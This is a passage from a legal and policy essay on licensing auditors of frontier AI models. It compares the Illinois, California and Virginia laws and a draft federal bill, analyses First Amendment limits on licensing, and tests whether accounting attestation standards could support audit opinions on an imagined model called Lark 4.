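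The first version of the audit clause, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), required an annual independent audit from 2027 and the lead auditor's signature. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed the amendment on May 11. It required only that the auditor's methods be "consistent with best practices" and set no requirements for the auditor's competence. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, was therefore right when he said in committee on May 13 that he saw nothing in it "that would prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor" (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*).

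Edly-Allen filed a second amendment on May 19. It postponed the audits to 2028 and added the qualifications now in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence" to perform the audit, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The report must list everyone involved in the audit and explain its methods, and the lead auditor must sign to certify the results.

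Schweikert traces the amendments to suggestions from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a non-profit that seeks AI regulation. The changes appear to have satisfied Curran, who became a chief co-sponsor on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The House passed the bill that day by 110 votes to none, after a 52–5 vote in the Senate. Two trade associations remained opposed. TechNet still complained of a lack of national standards and certifications, and NetChoice (2026) argued that the infrastructure for such audits did not exist.

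The second amendment made concessions to developers as well. The first version required the auditor to report any instance of non-compliance it identified, but the enacted law requires it to report "material deviations" and describe whether the developer has "substantially complied". The new wording is closer to the language of financial audit, in which small errors don't prevent a favourable opinion. The first version would also have let state officials read the report on request, except for anything that federal law required the company to withhold. The enacted law also lets the company redact the officials' copy to protect its trade secrets or security.

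Illinois law does not allow someone with no relevant experience to do the audit, but no official would intervene beforehand. The state has no register, examination or approval body for AI auditors. The developer decides whether its chosen auditor is competent and is liable if it chooses badly. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that fails to have the audit the act requires, and up to $3 million for a later violation. The act provides no penalty for the auditor, and Illinois cannot stop a careless auditor from taking another client, as a state board can with a CPA.

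The competence clause is also a slightly strange test, because the only evidence it specifies is whom the auditor has employed. An accounting firm that had already brought in frontier safety researchers could provide this evidence, as could an established evaluation lab. A new firm set up by a few respected researchers might struggle to provide it, however good they were.

The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" may cause more trouble. Accountants use it for the standards that govern audits of financial statements, and the Illinois act doesn't define it. If legislators meant it in that sense, they chose standards that fit the subject badly, since a CPA would normally examine a company's compliance with a safety framework under the attestation standards. They would also have favoured CPA firms, because an evaluation lab that claimed to follow CPAs' standards could run into the accountancy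 laws. If they meant whatever standards competent AI auditors generally accept, the lab avoids that problem, but the phrase means little, at least until those auditors agree on standards. Someone will probably have to settle which meaning applies before the first lead auditor signs.

The audit is also broader than the label "compliance" suggests, because it covers all of section 10 of the act. That section requires the developer to follow its published framework and forbids it to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. The ban doesn't apply to statements made reasonably and in good faith. Suppose Larkfield has announced that Lark 4 poses very little risk. An auditor who checked only the access logs and test dates could not say whether Larkfield had complied with all of section 10. The auditor would also have to judge whether the announcement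 was misleading, which means forming some view of the risk itself. This falls short of a safety opinion, since a reasonable mistake would not break the law, but it requires more than following a checklist.

In Illinois, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published with redactions. For security, it may require the auditor to read these on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Those restrictions could be awkward for auditors whose professional standards call for keeping records that support their conclusions. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which is more public disclosure than California's AB 1405 requires.

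Illinois audits start a year before California's register opens, and AB 1405 provides that it does not affect any audit required by another statute that takes effect before it does. Read literally, that could exempt an auditor who conducts an Illinois audit in San Francisco from registering in California. The drafters may have meant only California statutes, but if they also meant other states' statutes, the most important AI audits in the country could take place outside the register.

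### Virginia's study and the draft federal licence

Virginia's legislators began with a proposal closer to a true licence. Under HB 797, introduced in January 2026, the Virginia Information Technologies Agency would have licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), and an advisory board would have helped license and audit them, according to a summary by VPAP (2026), which tracks the state's politics. The governor approved a much reduced version on April 8 (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*, 2026). It orders the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the idea (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026).

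The act sensibly requires the commission to consider first whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, including whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" exist for levels of risk. The commission must examine a licensing scheme, and whether a state agency could run it, only if it recommends a framework. Its report was due on November 1, 2026, and any licence would need a further law. The scope is also wider than in Illinois, because Virginia's IVOs would assess AI models and applications against best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage. That could include a faulty medical chatbot as well as a frontier model.

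At the federal level, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill on June 4, 2026. They wanted comments before introducing it formally, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Every large frontier developer would have to retain at least one IVO licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that already tests models. The IVOs' assessments would be continuous and would cover cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Her office supported using private organisations on the grounds that they can adapt faster than a federal regulator.

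The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would reserve two tasks for licensed IVOs. They would check that a developer had obeyed the act and assess whether its framework, policies and safeguards were adequate to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines an acceptable level as one at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

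This comes very close to a safety opinion. To give one on Lark 4, an IVO would have to estimate both the chance that the model helps someone cause a mass killing and the good it might do in medicine or industry, then decide that the good outweighs the risk. Evaluators can supply evidence about the risk, but neither their training nor a CPA's obviously qualifies them to estimate the benefits. Weighing the two is a judgement about what risks a society should accept. A licence could establish who was allowed to make that judgement, but it would be much harder to establish by examination who was good at it.

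The draft has since led to a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Obernolte introduced it in July, with Trahan among five original co-sponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the earlier draft. Its sponsors say in their summary that it would set uniform national standards for independent audits, with duties that vary with the developer's size. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if that law required audits at least equivalent to those in SB 315. Anthropic, a developer that testified in favour of the Illinois bill, proposed in June 2026 to explore licences for evaluators.

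### The new laws beside the CPA licence

California allows only registered auditors to conduct the audits its register covers, but it doesn't test them. The state's IVO scheme will assess applicants, but approval won't give them an exclusive right to any work. Illinois requires audits and lets the developer choose the auditor. None of these enacted laws requires an individual to pass an examination before signing, and all of them allow an organisation to do the work. Accountancy laws, by contrast, are built around licensing individuals.

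| Law or proposal | Protected title | Reserved act | Entry test | Discipline | Who holds the permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPA licence (Uniform Accountancy Act) | "CPA" and similar titles | Issuing attest reports | National examination, among other conditions | State board of accountancy | Individuals, with a separate permit for firms |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | None | Offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit | None; disclosure and a fee | Removal from the register or referral to the Attorney General; the Board of Accountancy investigates CPAs | Any registered person, partnership or corporation |
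| California SB 813, criteria due by January 1, 2028 | None; a state designation as an IVO | None | Assessment against the agency's criteria | Suspension or loss of designation | Designated auditors, including universities and non-profits |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | None | None; developers must hire a competent third party | None set by the state; the developer judges competence | Civil penalties for the developer, none for the auditor | Nobody; the developer chooses |
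| Virginia HB 797, study due November 1, 2026 | None | None | None | None | Nobody |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | "IVO" defined as a licensed organisation | Audits and assessments of large frontier developers | Licence from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Joint federal and state enforcement of the act | Organisations |

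## Which statements about AI safety a licence could reserve

To create a true licence for AI auditors, a legislature would have to specify what unlicensed people may not do. California's register, the nearest thing so far, covers only audits on which compliance with state law depends. A licence for safety assessments in general could extend to university research and developers' own publications, depending on the statute's wording. It would also restrict what people may say about a matter of public concern, so it would have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

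### Three drafts and six hard cases

The broadest licensing rule, a publication ban, might read, "No unlicensed person may publish an assessment of the safety of a frontier AI model." A narrower rule, a sale ban, might cover only work done for the developer: "No unlicensed person may, for payment, assess the safety of a frontier model for its developer." The narrowest, a filing rule, would cover a single document: "The annual audit report that this act requires must bear the signature of a licensed AI auditor."

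| Hard case | Publication ban | Sale ban | Filing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An academic paper reports a dangerous capability | Licence needed | No licence, unless the developer paid for the work | No licence |
| A non-profit criticises a developer's risk report | Licence needed | No licence, unless the developer paid for the review | No licence |
| A developer publishes its own system card | Licence needed, without an exemption | No licence | No licence |
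| A government institute publishes test findings | Licence needed, without an exemption | No licence, if it charges nothing | No licence, but the findings don't count as the audit |
| A security firm publishes a ranking of models | Licence needed | No licence for the ranking; licence needed for tests sold to a developer | No licence |
| An AI system writes most of a report | Licence needed by whoever publishes it | Licence needed by whoever sells it to the developer | A licensed person must sign if it is the audit report |

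The publication ban would do the most harm when an outsider finds something wrong. Suppose a university team discovers that Lark 4, a model from the imaginary developer Larkfield, gives working instructions for making a toxin. The team may be mistaken, but other researchers can repeat the test. People could get hurt while the team looked for a licensed colleague to sign the paper. A non-profit such as METR, which has reviewed developers' risk reports, would need the state's permission to disagree with a company in print.

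Limiting the ban to statements that a model is safe might not save it, because the law would then restrict one answer to a question and allow the opposite answer. American courts are less willing to accept that than almost any other restriction on speech. The narrower ban would still suit the purpose of a licence, which is to prevent false assurance, and it would leave warnings alone.

A publication ban without an exemption would also forbid Larkfield's unlicensed staff to publish risk summaries that Illinois's AI law requires. From 2028, large developers must follow that law's framework rules and publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments whenever they deploy a new model. They may publish these summaries in a system card. Accountants avoid this conflict because a company prepares its own financial statements and the CPA reports on them. An AI licence would need a similar division.

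Government institutes also need an exemption from the publication ban, like the one the Uniform Accountancy Act gives public employees. Under the filing rule, however, a report from the UK AI Security Institute could not replace the audit unless the legislature allowed it, even if the institute knew far more about Lark 4 than any licensed auditor. The auditor could still use the institute's findings as evidence.

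A sale ban would leave most research and journalism alone and focus on the relationship most likely to bias an assessment. But payment is an awkward test for whether an evaluator needs a licence. An evaluation lab may take no fee but receive free access to an unreleased model and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. If that counts as payment, many non-profit evaluators would need licences. If it doesn't, developers could get around the ban by paying in kind. The security firm in the table might run the same tests on ten models, publish a ranking and sell Larkfield the detailed results for Lark 4. It would need a licence only for the private report, even though more people would rely on the public ranking.

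The sale ban could also push testing inside the companies. It would cover a contractor paid to spend a week trying to break Lark 4's safeguards, but not an employee who does the same work, because the employee sells nothing. Engineering has a similar gap. North Carolina, like every other state, lets manufacturers employ engineers without a licence, and the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against occupational licensing, cites an estimate that about 80% of working American engineers have none. That exemption makes some sense because manufacturers are held responsible for their products in other ways. In AI, outside testers are already scarce, and a licensing rule should not make them scarcer.

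Reports written by AI systems are easier to handle under the filing rule, because a named person must take responsibility for them. CPAs already sign work that unlicensed assistants have done under their supervision. But one licence holder could sign a hundred machine-written reports without reading them, so the statute would have to specify how much of the work the signatory must direct and check. An AI system probably wouldn't belong in the list of personnel that Illinois requires in its audit reports, but an honest account of the methodology would have to mention it.

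The filing rule does nothing where no statute requires a report. Even in a state that required one, Larkfield could publish a glowing assessment by an unlicensed consultant on the same page as the audit, and readers would have to know which of the two the law required.

### Could an evaluation lab sign the Illinois audit?

Illinois has created a duty to file an audit report but no licence to sign it. Its AI law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase accountants use, so a lab with no CPAs might be practising public accountancy if it signed the report. It could probably avoid this by choosing its words carefully.

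The rule on signing opinions on financial statements, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Practicing as a licensed CPA*, doesn't cover an audit of Larkfield's safety framework, because that audit isn't an opinion on a financial statement. The section limits other attestation only for people who use the CPA title, and a 2025 act that revised several parts of the accountancy law didn't change that. The General Assembly's *Criminal penalties*, as worded before that revision, covered unlicensed assurance on financial statements and misuse of the title, but its offence of unlicensed practice did not extend to attesting to other things.

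Some doubt remains because the *Illinois Public Accounting Act* gives as one of its purposes the dependability of information used for "assessing the status or performance" of enterprises, which could describe an AI audit. But a statement of purpose doesn't create an offence. The greater risk for the lab is the separate ban on holding oneself out to practise as a licensed CPA. If its report began, "We conducted our audit in accordance with generally accepted auditing standards," readers would associate that sentence with CPAs, and the state could argue that the lab had passed itself off as a CPA firm.

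A safer version would be: "We conducted this audit using the standards and practices listed in Appendix A, which we consider appropriate under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. We are not certified public accountants." The signatory could still be called the lead auditor, since the AI law uses that term and the accountancy law reserves only accountants' titles. The lab would need similar care with the part of the report that assesses the developer's "internal controls", which is also an accountants' term and which DLA Piper notes the AI law does not define. The Illinois General Assembly's *Exemption from Act*, part of the accountancy law, allows an employee to make audits if nobody implies that a CPA was involved, but this would be of little use because the AI law requires a third party.

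The AI law's own competence test supports the lab, because it doesn't mention CPAs. *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed the bill, expected developers to be able to use either the four largest accounting firms or evaluators such as METR and Transluce. If the disputed phrase meant only the AICPA's auditing standards, the legislature would have shut out those evaluators without saying so. That reading seems unlikely, but a one-line amendment before 2028 would be a cheaper way to settle the question than a lawsuit.

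### What the free speech cases allow

American courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its subject. The government must prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive this test. A law that discriminates by viewpoint, favouring one opinion on the subject over another, is even harder to defend. Intermediate scrutiny is a milder test, which requires the government to show that its rule serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

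Some lower courts used to give states more freedom to regulate "professional speech", meaning what licensed people say in their work. The Supreme Court rejected that category in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required certain clinics that opposed abortion to post notices telling patients that the state paid for qualifying abortions. The Court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made the clinics deliver the state's message. The Court kept two exceptions that matter for licensing, under which a state may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech and may regulate professional conduct in ways that affect speech only incidentally.

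*NIFLA* remains good law, and the Supreme Court extended its reasoning in March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado whose work with clients consists only of talking. State law forbade counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but let them support a minor who was exploring or changing it. Eight of the nine justices held that the law, as applied to Chiles's conversations, discriminated based on viewpoint. They sent the case back because the lower courts had applied too weak a test.

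Colorado had argued that it was regulating treatment, and Justice Jackson agreed in dissent that states have long controlled what professionals say as part of medical care. The majority replied that calling speech a treatment doesn't turn it into conduct. It said a restriction on speech is incidental if the speech is closely tied to separate unlawful conduct or if the law has nothing to do with the speech's content. For example, a ban on outdoor fires may stop someone from burning a flag in protest.

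The decision left licensing in place. The Supreme Court observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications, and that a state's interest in qualifications doesn't entitle it to dictate a professional's point of view. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, added that a law that restricted a subject without favouring a viewpoint would raise a harder question. Before the ruling, the engineers' society NSPE had warned in *Supreme Court Case Could Shape Future Professional Licensure* that almost any service involving words, drawings or plans might be recast as speech. The Court didn't go that far, but its ruling left room for that argument.

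A retired engineer had already won a case much closer to AI evaluation. Wayne Nutt worked as a chemical engineer in North Carolina for decades without a licence, under the exemption for manufacturers' employees. In 2020 he agreed to testify as an expert for homeowners who blamed a badly designed drainage system for flooding during Hurricane Florence. He calculated how much water one pipe could carry when partly blocked, and wrote a report. The state engineering board told him that his report and testimony amounted to practising engineering without a licence, which is a crime.

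The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, in *Nutt v. Ritter* (2023), ruled for Nutt. The board said it was regulating the investigation behind the report, but the court held that investigating, calculating and writing were all part of creating protected speech. The court thought strict scrutiny should apply, because the ban depended on whether the report contained engineering opinions, but found that the ban failed even intermediate scrutiny. The board had no evidence that it had seriously considered less restrictive options, such as relying on its existing rule that only licensed engineers may use the official stamp. The board's own expert had testified that the public would probably treat the stamp as a sign of competence and accountability.

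Nutt's victory is final because the board let the deadline for an appeal pass in January 2024, according to Suderman (2024) of the Institute for Justice, which represented him. But it has lost some of its value as a precedent. In May 2024 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the same board's power to stop an unlicensed drone photographer from selling aerial maps with measurable data. In *Petition for Rehearing*, Guidry, Gedge and Knight (2026) list the factors the judges considered: whether the speech has economic, legal, safety or health consequences, whether it takes place in a traditionally public space, and whether the state is trying to suppress dissent. The judges decided that the licence mainly regulated conduct, and they applied a looser test than the one the board had failed in Nutt's case.

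*Chiles* casts doubt on that approach, but the Supreme Court hasn't resolved the conflict. On April 20, 2026, it declined to hear the photographer's case and a similar one from California (Suderman, 2026). The same day, it left in place a ruling in favour of a Texas veterinarian whom a state board had disciplined for practising online (Mealey's, *High Court Denies Certiorari In Dispute Over Texas Internet Veterinary Practice*, 2026). The Court does not decide who was right when it declines to hear a case. The photographer's lawyers, Guidry and colleagues, asked it to reconsider. *Drones, Maps and the First Amendment*, by the law firm MG+M, described their request as still pending in June.

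A publication ban on AI safety assessments would almost certainly fail under any of these tests. It would restrict assessments because of their subject, cover public debate, and stop people from criticising powerful companies. The academic paper and the non-profit's review resemble Nutt's report, except that they would reach many more readers.

How a court would rule on the sale ban is harder to predict. A court applying the Fourth Circuit's factors might treat the licence as a rule about conduct, because a confidential report to Larkfield has consequences for public safety and isn't part of public debate. Under the two questions in *Chiles*, the evaluator would have the better argument, because assessing a model isn't tied to any separate crime and the ban depends on the subject of the assessment. Payment wouldn't settle the matter, since Chiles had clients too. The state's best reply would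 be that the law controls who may practise, not what they must say, as North Carolina's lawyers argued in the drone case (quoted in Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rejects NC drone company owner's licensing dispute*). In 2025 the appeals court in New York accepted a version of that argument when it held that the state's ban on unlicensed legal practice was neutral as to content, but it still sent the case back for intermediate scrutiny.

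A legislature could avoid much of this trouble by regulating dangerous testing directly. A rule requiring evaluators to keep their test systems off the live internet would apply regardless of what they later wrote, much like the ban on outdoor fires.

The filing rule looks far safer, because it stops nobody from speaking. An unlicensed lab could test Lark 4, publish a damning report and sell Larkfield a copy, but the state would not accept that report as the annual audit. North Carolina uses the engineer's stamp in a similar way, requiring it for certain building permits, and the judge in Nutt's case thought the board should have considered a similar alternative. The rule would be safer still if the statute placed the duty on the developer, as Illinois does, and punished Larkfield for filing the wrong kind of report.

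*Chiles* could nonetheless limit what a licensing board does after an auditor signs. A board could surely punish an auditor who invented test results, because fraud has never had much protection. It could probably also punish one who skipped required tests. Discipline would be more vulnerable to challenge if the auditor did all the required work but concluded that Lark 4's risk was acceptable when most of the profession disagreed. The Supreme Court warned that a prevailing standard of care "cannot mark the outer boundary" of what professionals may say. A state could answer that an official audit differs from a conversation with a client, and it might win. But in a field with few settled standards, the board would have little besides the profession's prevailing view to support its case.

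### What a reserved title would stop

Reserving a title such as "certified AI safety auditor" raises fewer constitutional problems than restricting the work itself, because a false claim to hold a certificate misleads people. Dana Reyes, an uncertified researcher, couldn't sign a report as a "certified AI safety auditor" but could still write, "I am an independent researcher. I tested Lark 4 for two weeks and I believe it is safe to release." None of the six hard cases would require a certificate, and a careless consultant could keep selling opinions under a different title. The reserved title would mainly help people who wanted to choose a certified auditor, and the state could revoke it from bad auditors.

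The state would also have limited control over how people described genuine qualifications. Florida's accountancy board reprimanded Silvia Ibanez, a lawyer with an active CPA licence, for putting "CPA" and "CFP" (certified financial planner, a credential from a private body) on her business cards, law firm stationery and telephone directory listing. In *Ibanez v. Florida Department of Business and Professional Regulation* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the board could not punish her for either, because both descriptions were true and the board had shown no evidence that they had misled anyone. All nine justices agreed about "CPA", and seven about "CFP". The Court has never overruled the decision.

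The second part of *Ibanez* matters more for AI, because a private body could easily start issuing a "certified AI safety auditor" diploma before any state created the title. If the body had real standards and the holder described the diploma accurately, a state that later reserved the same words would have trouble stopping the holder from using them. It would need evidence that the public confused the private diploma with the state's certificate. A legislature that plans to reserve a title should therefore choose a distinctive one, perhaps one that includes the state's name.

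Ordinary words are harder to reserve. Mats Järlström, who trained as an electrical engineer in Sweden, studied the timing of yellow traffic lights in Oregon and sent his findings to the authorities. The state engineering board fined him $500 for practising without a licence and objected to his calling himself an engineer. In *Järlström v. Aldridge* (2018), a federal court held that Oregon could not reserve the bare word "engineer", because many people use it truthfully without holding a licence. The state could still protect "professional engineer". The court also stopped the board from punishing Järlström for discussing traffic lights outside professional work. Techdirt's *Federal Court Says First Amendment Protects Engineers Who Offer Expert Testimony* calls the outcome a complete win for him.

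"Auditor" is at least as common a word as "engineer". People audit hospitals, websites and energy use, and California's own law calls anyone who assesses an AI model for a third party an "AI auditor". A state could probably reserve "state-certified AI auditor", but it would struggle to reserve "AI auditor". Some narrower restrictions on wording may also face new challenges. The Center for Individual Rights argues in its *CIR Statement on Chiles v. Salazar* that Louisiana cannot restrict one group's accurate descriptions of its work to favour another group of licensed practitioners. CPA firms and evaluation labs could easily have a similar dispute.

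A state might instead require unlicensed evaluators to disclose that they have no licence, much as accountancy boards offer bookkeepers wording they can safely use. A court might still strike down that requirement. In *NIFLA*, the Court also rejected California's rule that unlicensed pregnancy centres say they were unlicensed, in a 29-word notice that some had to print in many languages. The state hadn't shown a real need for the notice, and the burden was too heavy. One short sentence in a report sold to a developer would be much easier to defend than a long warning on every blog post about AI.

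The title also has to be accurate. If the examination tested only whether someone could check a company's records against its framework, the title "certified AI safety auditor" would mislead readers, who might assume that the holder could judge whether a model was safe. "Certified AI compliance auditor" would describe only what the examination had tested.

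## Whether criteria exist against which an auditor could give a safety opinion

Restricting who may sign AI safety opinions is of little use unless someone can properly give one. Accountants are supposed to check whether they can properly give an opinion before they accept a client. Their standards list conditions that the work must meet, and a CPA should normally decline work that fails any of them. Nobody wrote these conditions with AI in mind, so they are a fairly neutral test of whether developers' safety claims are ready for an auditor.

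### What must hold before an auditor accepts

The AICPA's attestation standards are divided into numbered "AT-C" sections. AT-C 105 applies to every attestation engagement and AT-C 205 to examinations, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*. Other sections cover particular subjects, such as compliance with laws, but none covers AI. The AICPA based AT-C 105 and AT-C 205 on an international standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), as the Journal of Accountancy noted when the two sections came out. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issued that standard, which covers assurance on almost anything except past financial results.

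The standards distinguish the subject matter, which is the thing examined, from the criteria, which are the benchmarks used to judge it. Larkfield, the imaginary developer of Lark 4, has promised that only forty named employees will have access to the model's weights. The subject matter is access to the weights, and the criteria are the list of names and the rule that nobody else may have access. Larkfield applies the criteria to the subject matter and states, "Only the forty named employees had access in 2028." The auditor gives an opinion on that statement.

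Before accepting an engagement, the auditor must decide whether the subject matter is appropriate, meaning that it can be identified and measured consistently against the criteria. The criteria must be suitable and available to the report's intended readers. The auditor must also expect to obtain enough evidence. The engagement needs a rational purpose too, which is doubtful if the client mainly wants to put a respected name beside its product. CPA Exam Coach's study guide *Attestation Engagement Reports A20-238x* gives a similar list for American CPAs and adds that the practitioner must be independent.

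Most of the difficulty with AI lies in the word "suitable". The IAASB gives suitable criteria five attributes.

| Attribute | What it requires | A criterion for Lark 4 that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps readers make decisions | "Lark 4 answers within two seconds," in a report on weapons risk |
| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing that could reasonably change readers' decisions | "Lark 4 refuses weapons requests in English," when it also answers in Russian |
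| Reliability | Different practitioners get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | "Lark 4 has strong safeguards" |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | "Lark 4 passes the tests that Larkfield selected after seeing the scores" |
| Understandability | The intended readers can follow the result | "Lark 4 scores 3.2 on Larkfield's internal scale," with no explanation |

The AICPA's list has four attributes, with "objectivity" and "measurability" in place of the IAASB's neutrality and reliability. Neither list requires numbers, but the IAASB rules out vague expectations and one person's judgement of their own experience as criteria. A tester who feels reassured after a week with Lark 4 may be right, but another tester couldn't apply the same benchmark.

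Criteria can come from a law, an expert body or the company itself. The auditor may presume that criteria are suitable if they are set by law or by a recognised body that follows an open process, unless something suggests otherwise. The auditor cannot presume this of criteria written for a single engagement, which are unsuitable if they would produce a misleading report.

An auditor who finds a condition missing must first try to get the client to fix it. If that fails, the auditor must decline the engagement unless the law requires it, and in that case may not claim in the report to have followed the standard. A legislature can therefore compel an auditor to sign a safety opinion even when a condition is missing, but the opinion still won't meet the profession's own rules.

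An auditor who discovers the problem after starting must consider withdrawing. One who stays cannot give a clean opinion and must choose between a qualified opinion, which accepts the claim except for a stated matter; an adverse opinion, which rejects it; and a disclaimer, which reaches no conclusion.

### Examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures

An auditor cannot avoid these conditions by offering a weaker kind of report, such as a review of Lark 4's safety instead of an examination. A review gives only limited assurance, in this case that the auditor found nothing alarming. Under the IAASB's rules, a subject that is inappropriate for reasonable assurance is also inappropriate for limited assurance, and an auditor may not switch from one to the other because there is too little evidence.

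A review requires less work than an examination, but the claim must still be one that an auditor could examine. To examine Larkfield's claim about the weights, an auditor would probably test whether the logging system records every access, since a match between the logs and the list of names wouldn't support the claim if engineers could bypass the logs. In a review, the auditor might ask how the system works, compare some of the logs with the list and follow up anything odd. The auditor would then conclude, "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially misstated."

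An agreed-upon procedures report leaves the judgement to the reader, and the IAASB doesn't count it as assurance. American CPAs must still normally be independent to issue one, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Sensiba already sells such reports on the performance of companies' AI models, arguing on its sales page, *AI Accuracy*, that ordinary SOC reports do not validate a model's logic or bias.

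CPAs may also do the measuring themselves. The AICPA's *SSAE No. 21, Direct Examination Engagements* (2020) introduced direct examinations, in which the company need not evaluate itself first. This suits model testing, where an outsider often wants to run the test instead of checking the developer's results.

### "The developer followed its published framework"

In the first of three invented engagements, Larkfield asks an auditor to examine its claim that it followed its safety framework during 2028. The auditor might be able to write, "In our opinion, Larkfield's statement that it complied with sections 2 to 5 of its safety framework during 2028 is fairly stated, in all material respects."

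This engagement can meet all the conditions. Auditors have long reported on conduct, and the PCAOB's *AT Section 101* lists compliance with laws among the subjects a practitioner may attest to. The framework is public, so readers can see the criteria. The auditor can examine logs and test records and question staff, and Illinois will require developers to provide what the auditor reasonably needs.

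The main weakness of the criteria is vague wording. Larkfield's forty names and its promise to test before release are clear enough. But suppose that in section 6 Larkfield promises "appropriate" measures to protect its model weights from theft by foreign governments. One auditor might accept background checks and encryption, while another might expect the weights to be kept on machines with no internet connection. Because auditors could disagree in this way, section 6 fails the test of reliability, and the sample opinion leaves it out.

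The IAASB lets an auditor limit a report to the parts of a subject that have suitable criteria, but the report may have to explain that it doesn't cover the rest. That explanation would matter a lot here, because theft by a foreign government may worry readers more than anything in sections 2 to 5, and few of them will notice a missing section number. Larkfield could fix the problem by defining "appropriate" before the year begins.

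Auditors would also have to decide which breaches are material. In accounts, an auditor can compare an error with the company's profit, but there is no comparable figure for judging a breach in which one more engineer than allowed saw the model's weights. Audits outside AI face the same difficulty. In 2020 the AICPA issued guidance on materiality for subjects that practitioners cannot quantify, including security controls (CPA Practice Advisor, 2020), but it isn't binding. A sensible auditor would probably treat an engineer who opened a file by mistake differently from a contractor who copied the whole model, and would explain the reasoning to readers.

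If the law requires a developer to follow its own framework, a CPA could not offer a cheaper review of whether it did, because the AICPA's standard on reviews, AT-C 210, does not allow reviews of compliance with laws. The CPA could offer only a full examination or agreed-upon procedures.

The more serious objection is that Larkfield wrote the criteria itself, so it could pass by promising little. The IAASB partly anticipates this when it says that an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended readers helped choose the criteria. The public has no such role in Larkfield's framework. A legislature could act for the public by setting minimum contents for such frameworks, and each precise minimum would make the audit more useful.

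### "The model scored below a set threshold on a named test"

In the second engagement, Larkfield claims that Lark 4 solved fewer than half of the 200 laboratory problems. It solved 88. An auditor who ran the test directly could write: "In our opinion, the version of Lark 4 identified in Appendix A solved fewer than 100 of the 200 problems in Test B, under the conditions described in Appendix C. We express no opinion on whether Test B measures how dangerous the model is."

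The first sentence depends on testing rules in Appendix C, which would have to state how many attempts the model got at each problem, which tools it could use, whether its safeguards were on and how graders treated a partly correct answer. These rules make the criteria reliable in the auditor's sense, because without them two competent testers could report very different scores for the same model. They also make the evidence easy to obtain, because the auditor can follow them to run the test again.

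The claim must also stay within the evidence. The result of 88 out of 200 describes only one run. An auditor might well refuse to sign if Larkfield claimed instead that Lark 4 would solve fewer than half of all problems of this kind. If the 200 problems were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 51%, which includes rates above half.

Making the criteria available to readers is somewhat difficult, since publishing the test questions would let developers train their models on the answers and might help someone build a weapon. A reasonable solution is to treat the scoring rules and the threshold as the criteria and publish those, while keeping the questions confidential as part of the measuring instrument. The IAASB also lets an auditor use criteria that only the intended readers can see, if the report includes a warning, but that helps little when the intended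 readers are the general public.

This engagement could fail on completeness. The IAASB asks an auditor who reports on one part of a subject to consider whether the company has left out more important parts with less favourable results. Suppose that Lark 4 did badly on a second biological test, and Larkfield asked for an opinion only on the first. The opinion would be true but could still mislead a reader. An auditor also cannot use auditing standards to determine whether even the full set of tests predicts real danger, because that is a scientific question.

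It may be more honest here for the auditor to issue an agreed-upon procedures report, which would state only what was done and found: "We ran Test B once on the version of Lark 4 identified in Appendix A. The model solved 88 of 200 problems." Specialists would lose no information. Other readers would lose the auditor's opinion, but all they would have learned from it is that the model solved fewer than 100 problems.

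### "The model poses no unacceptable catastrophic risk"

The third claim is the one most people would want an auditor to sign. In the usual form, the report would read, "In our opinion, Lark 4 poses no unacceptable catastrophic risk." Under the accountants' standards, nobody could properly give this opinion today.

The criteria fail first because "unacceptable" leaves undefined how likely a catastrophe would have to be, how many people it would have to harm and who must accept the risk. One expert might tolerate a small chance that Lark 4 helps a terrorist because the model also speeds up medical research, while another might tolerate none. They could agree on every fact about the model and still sign opposite opinions, which is the inconsistency that the reliability test is meant to prevent.

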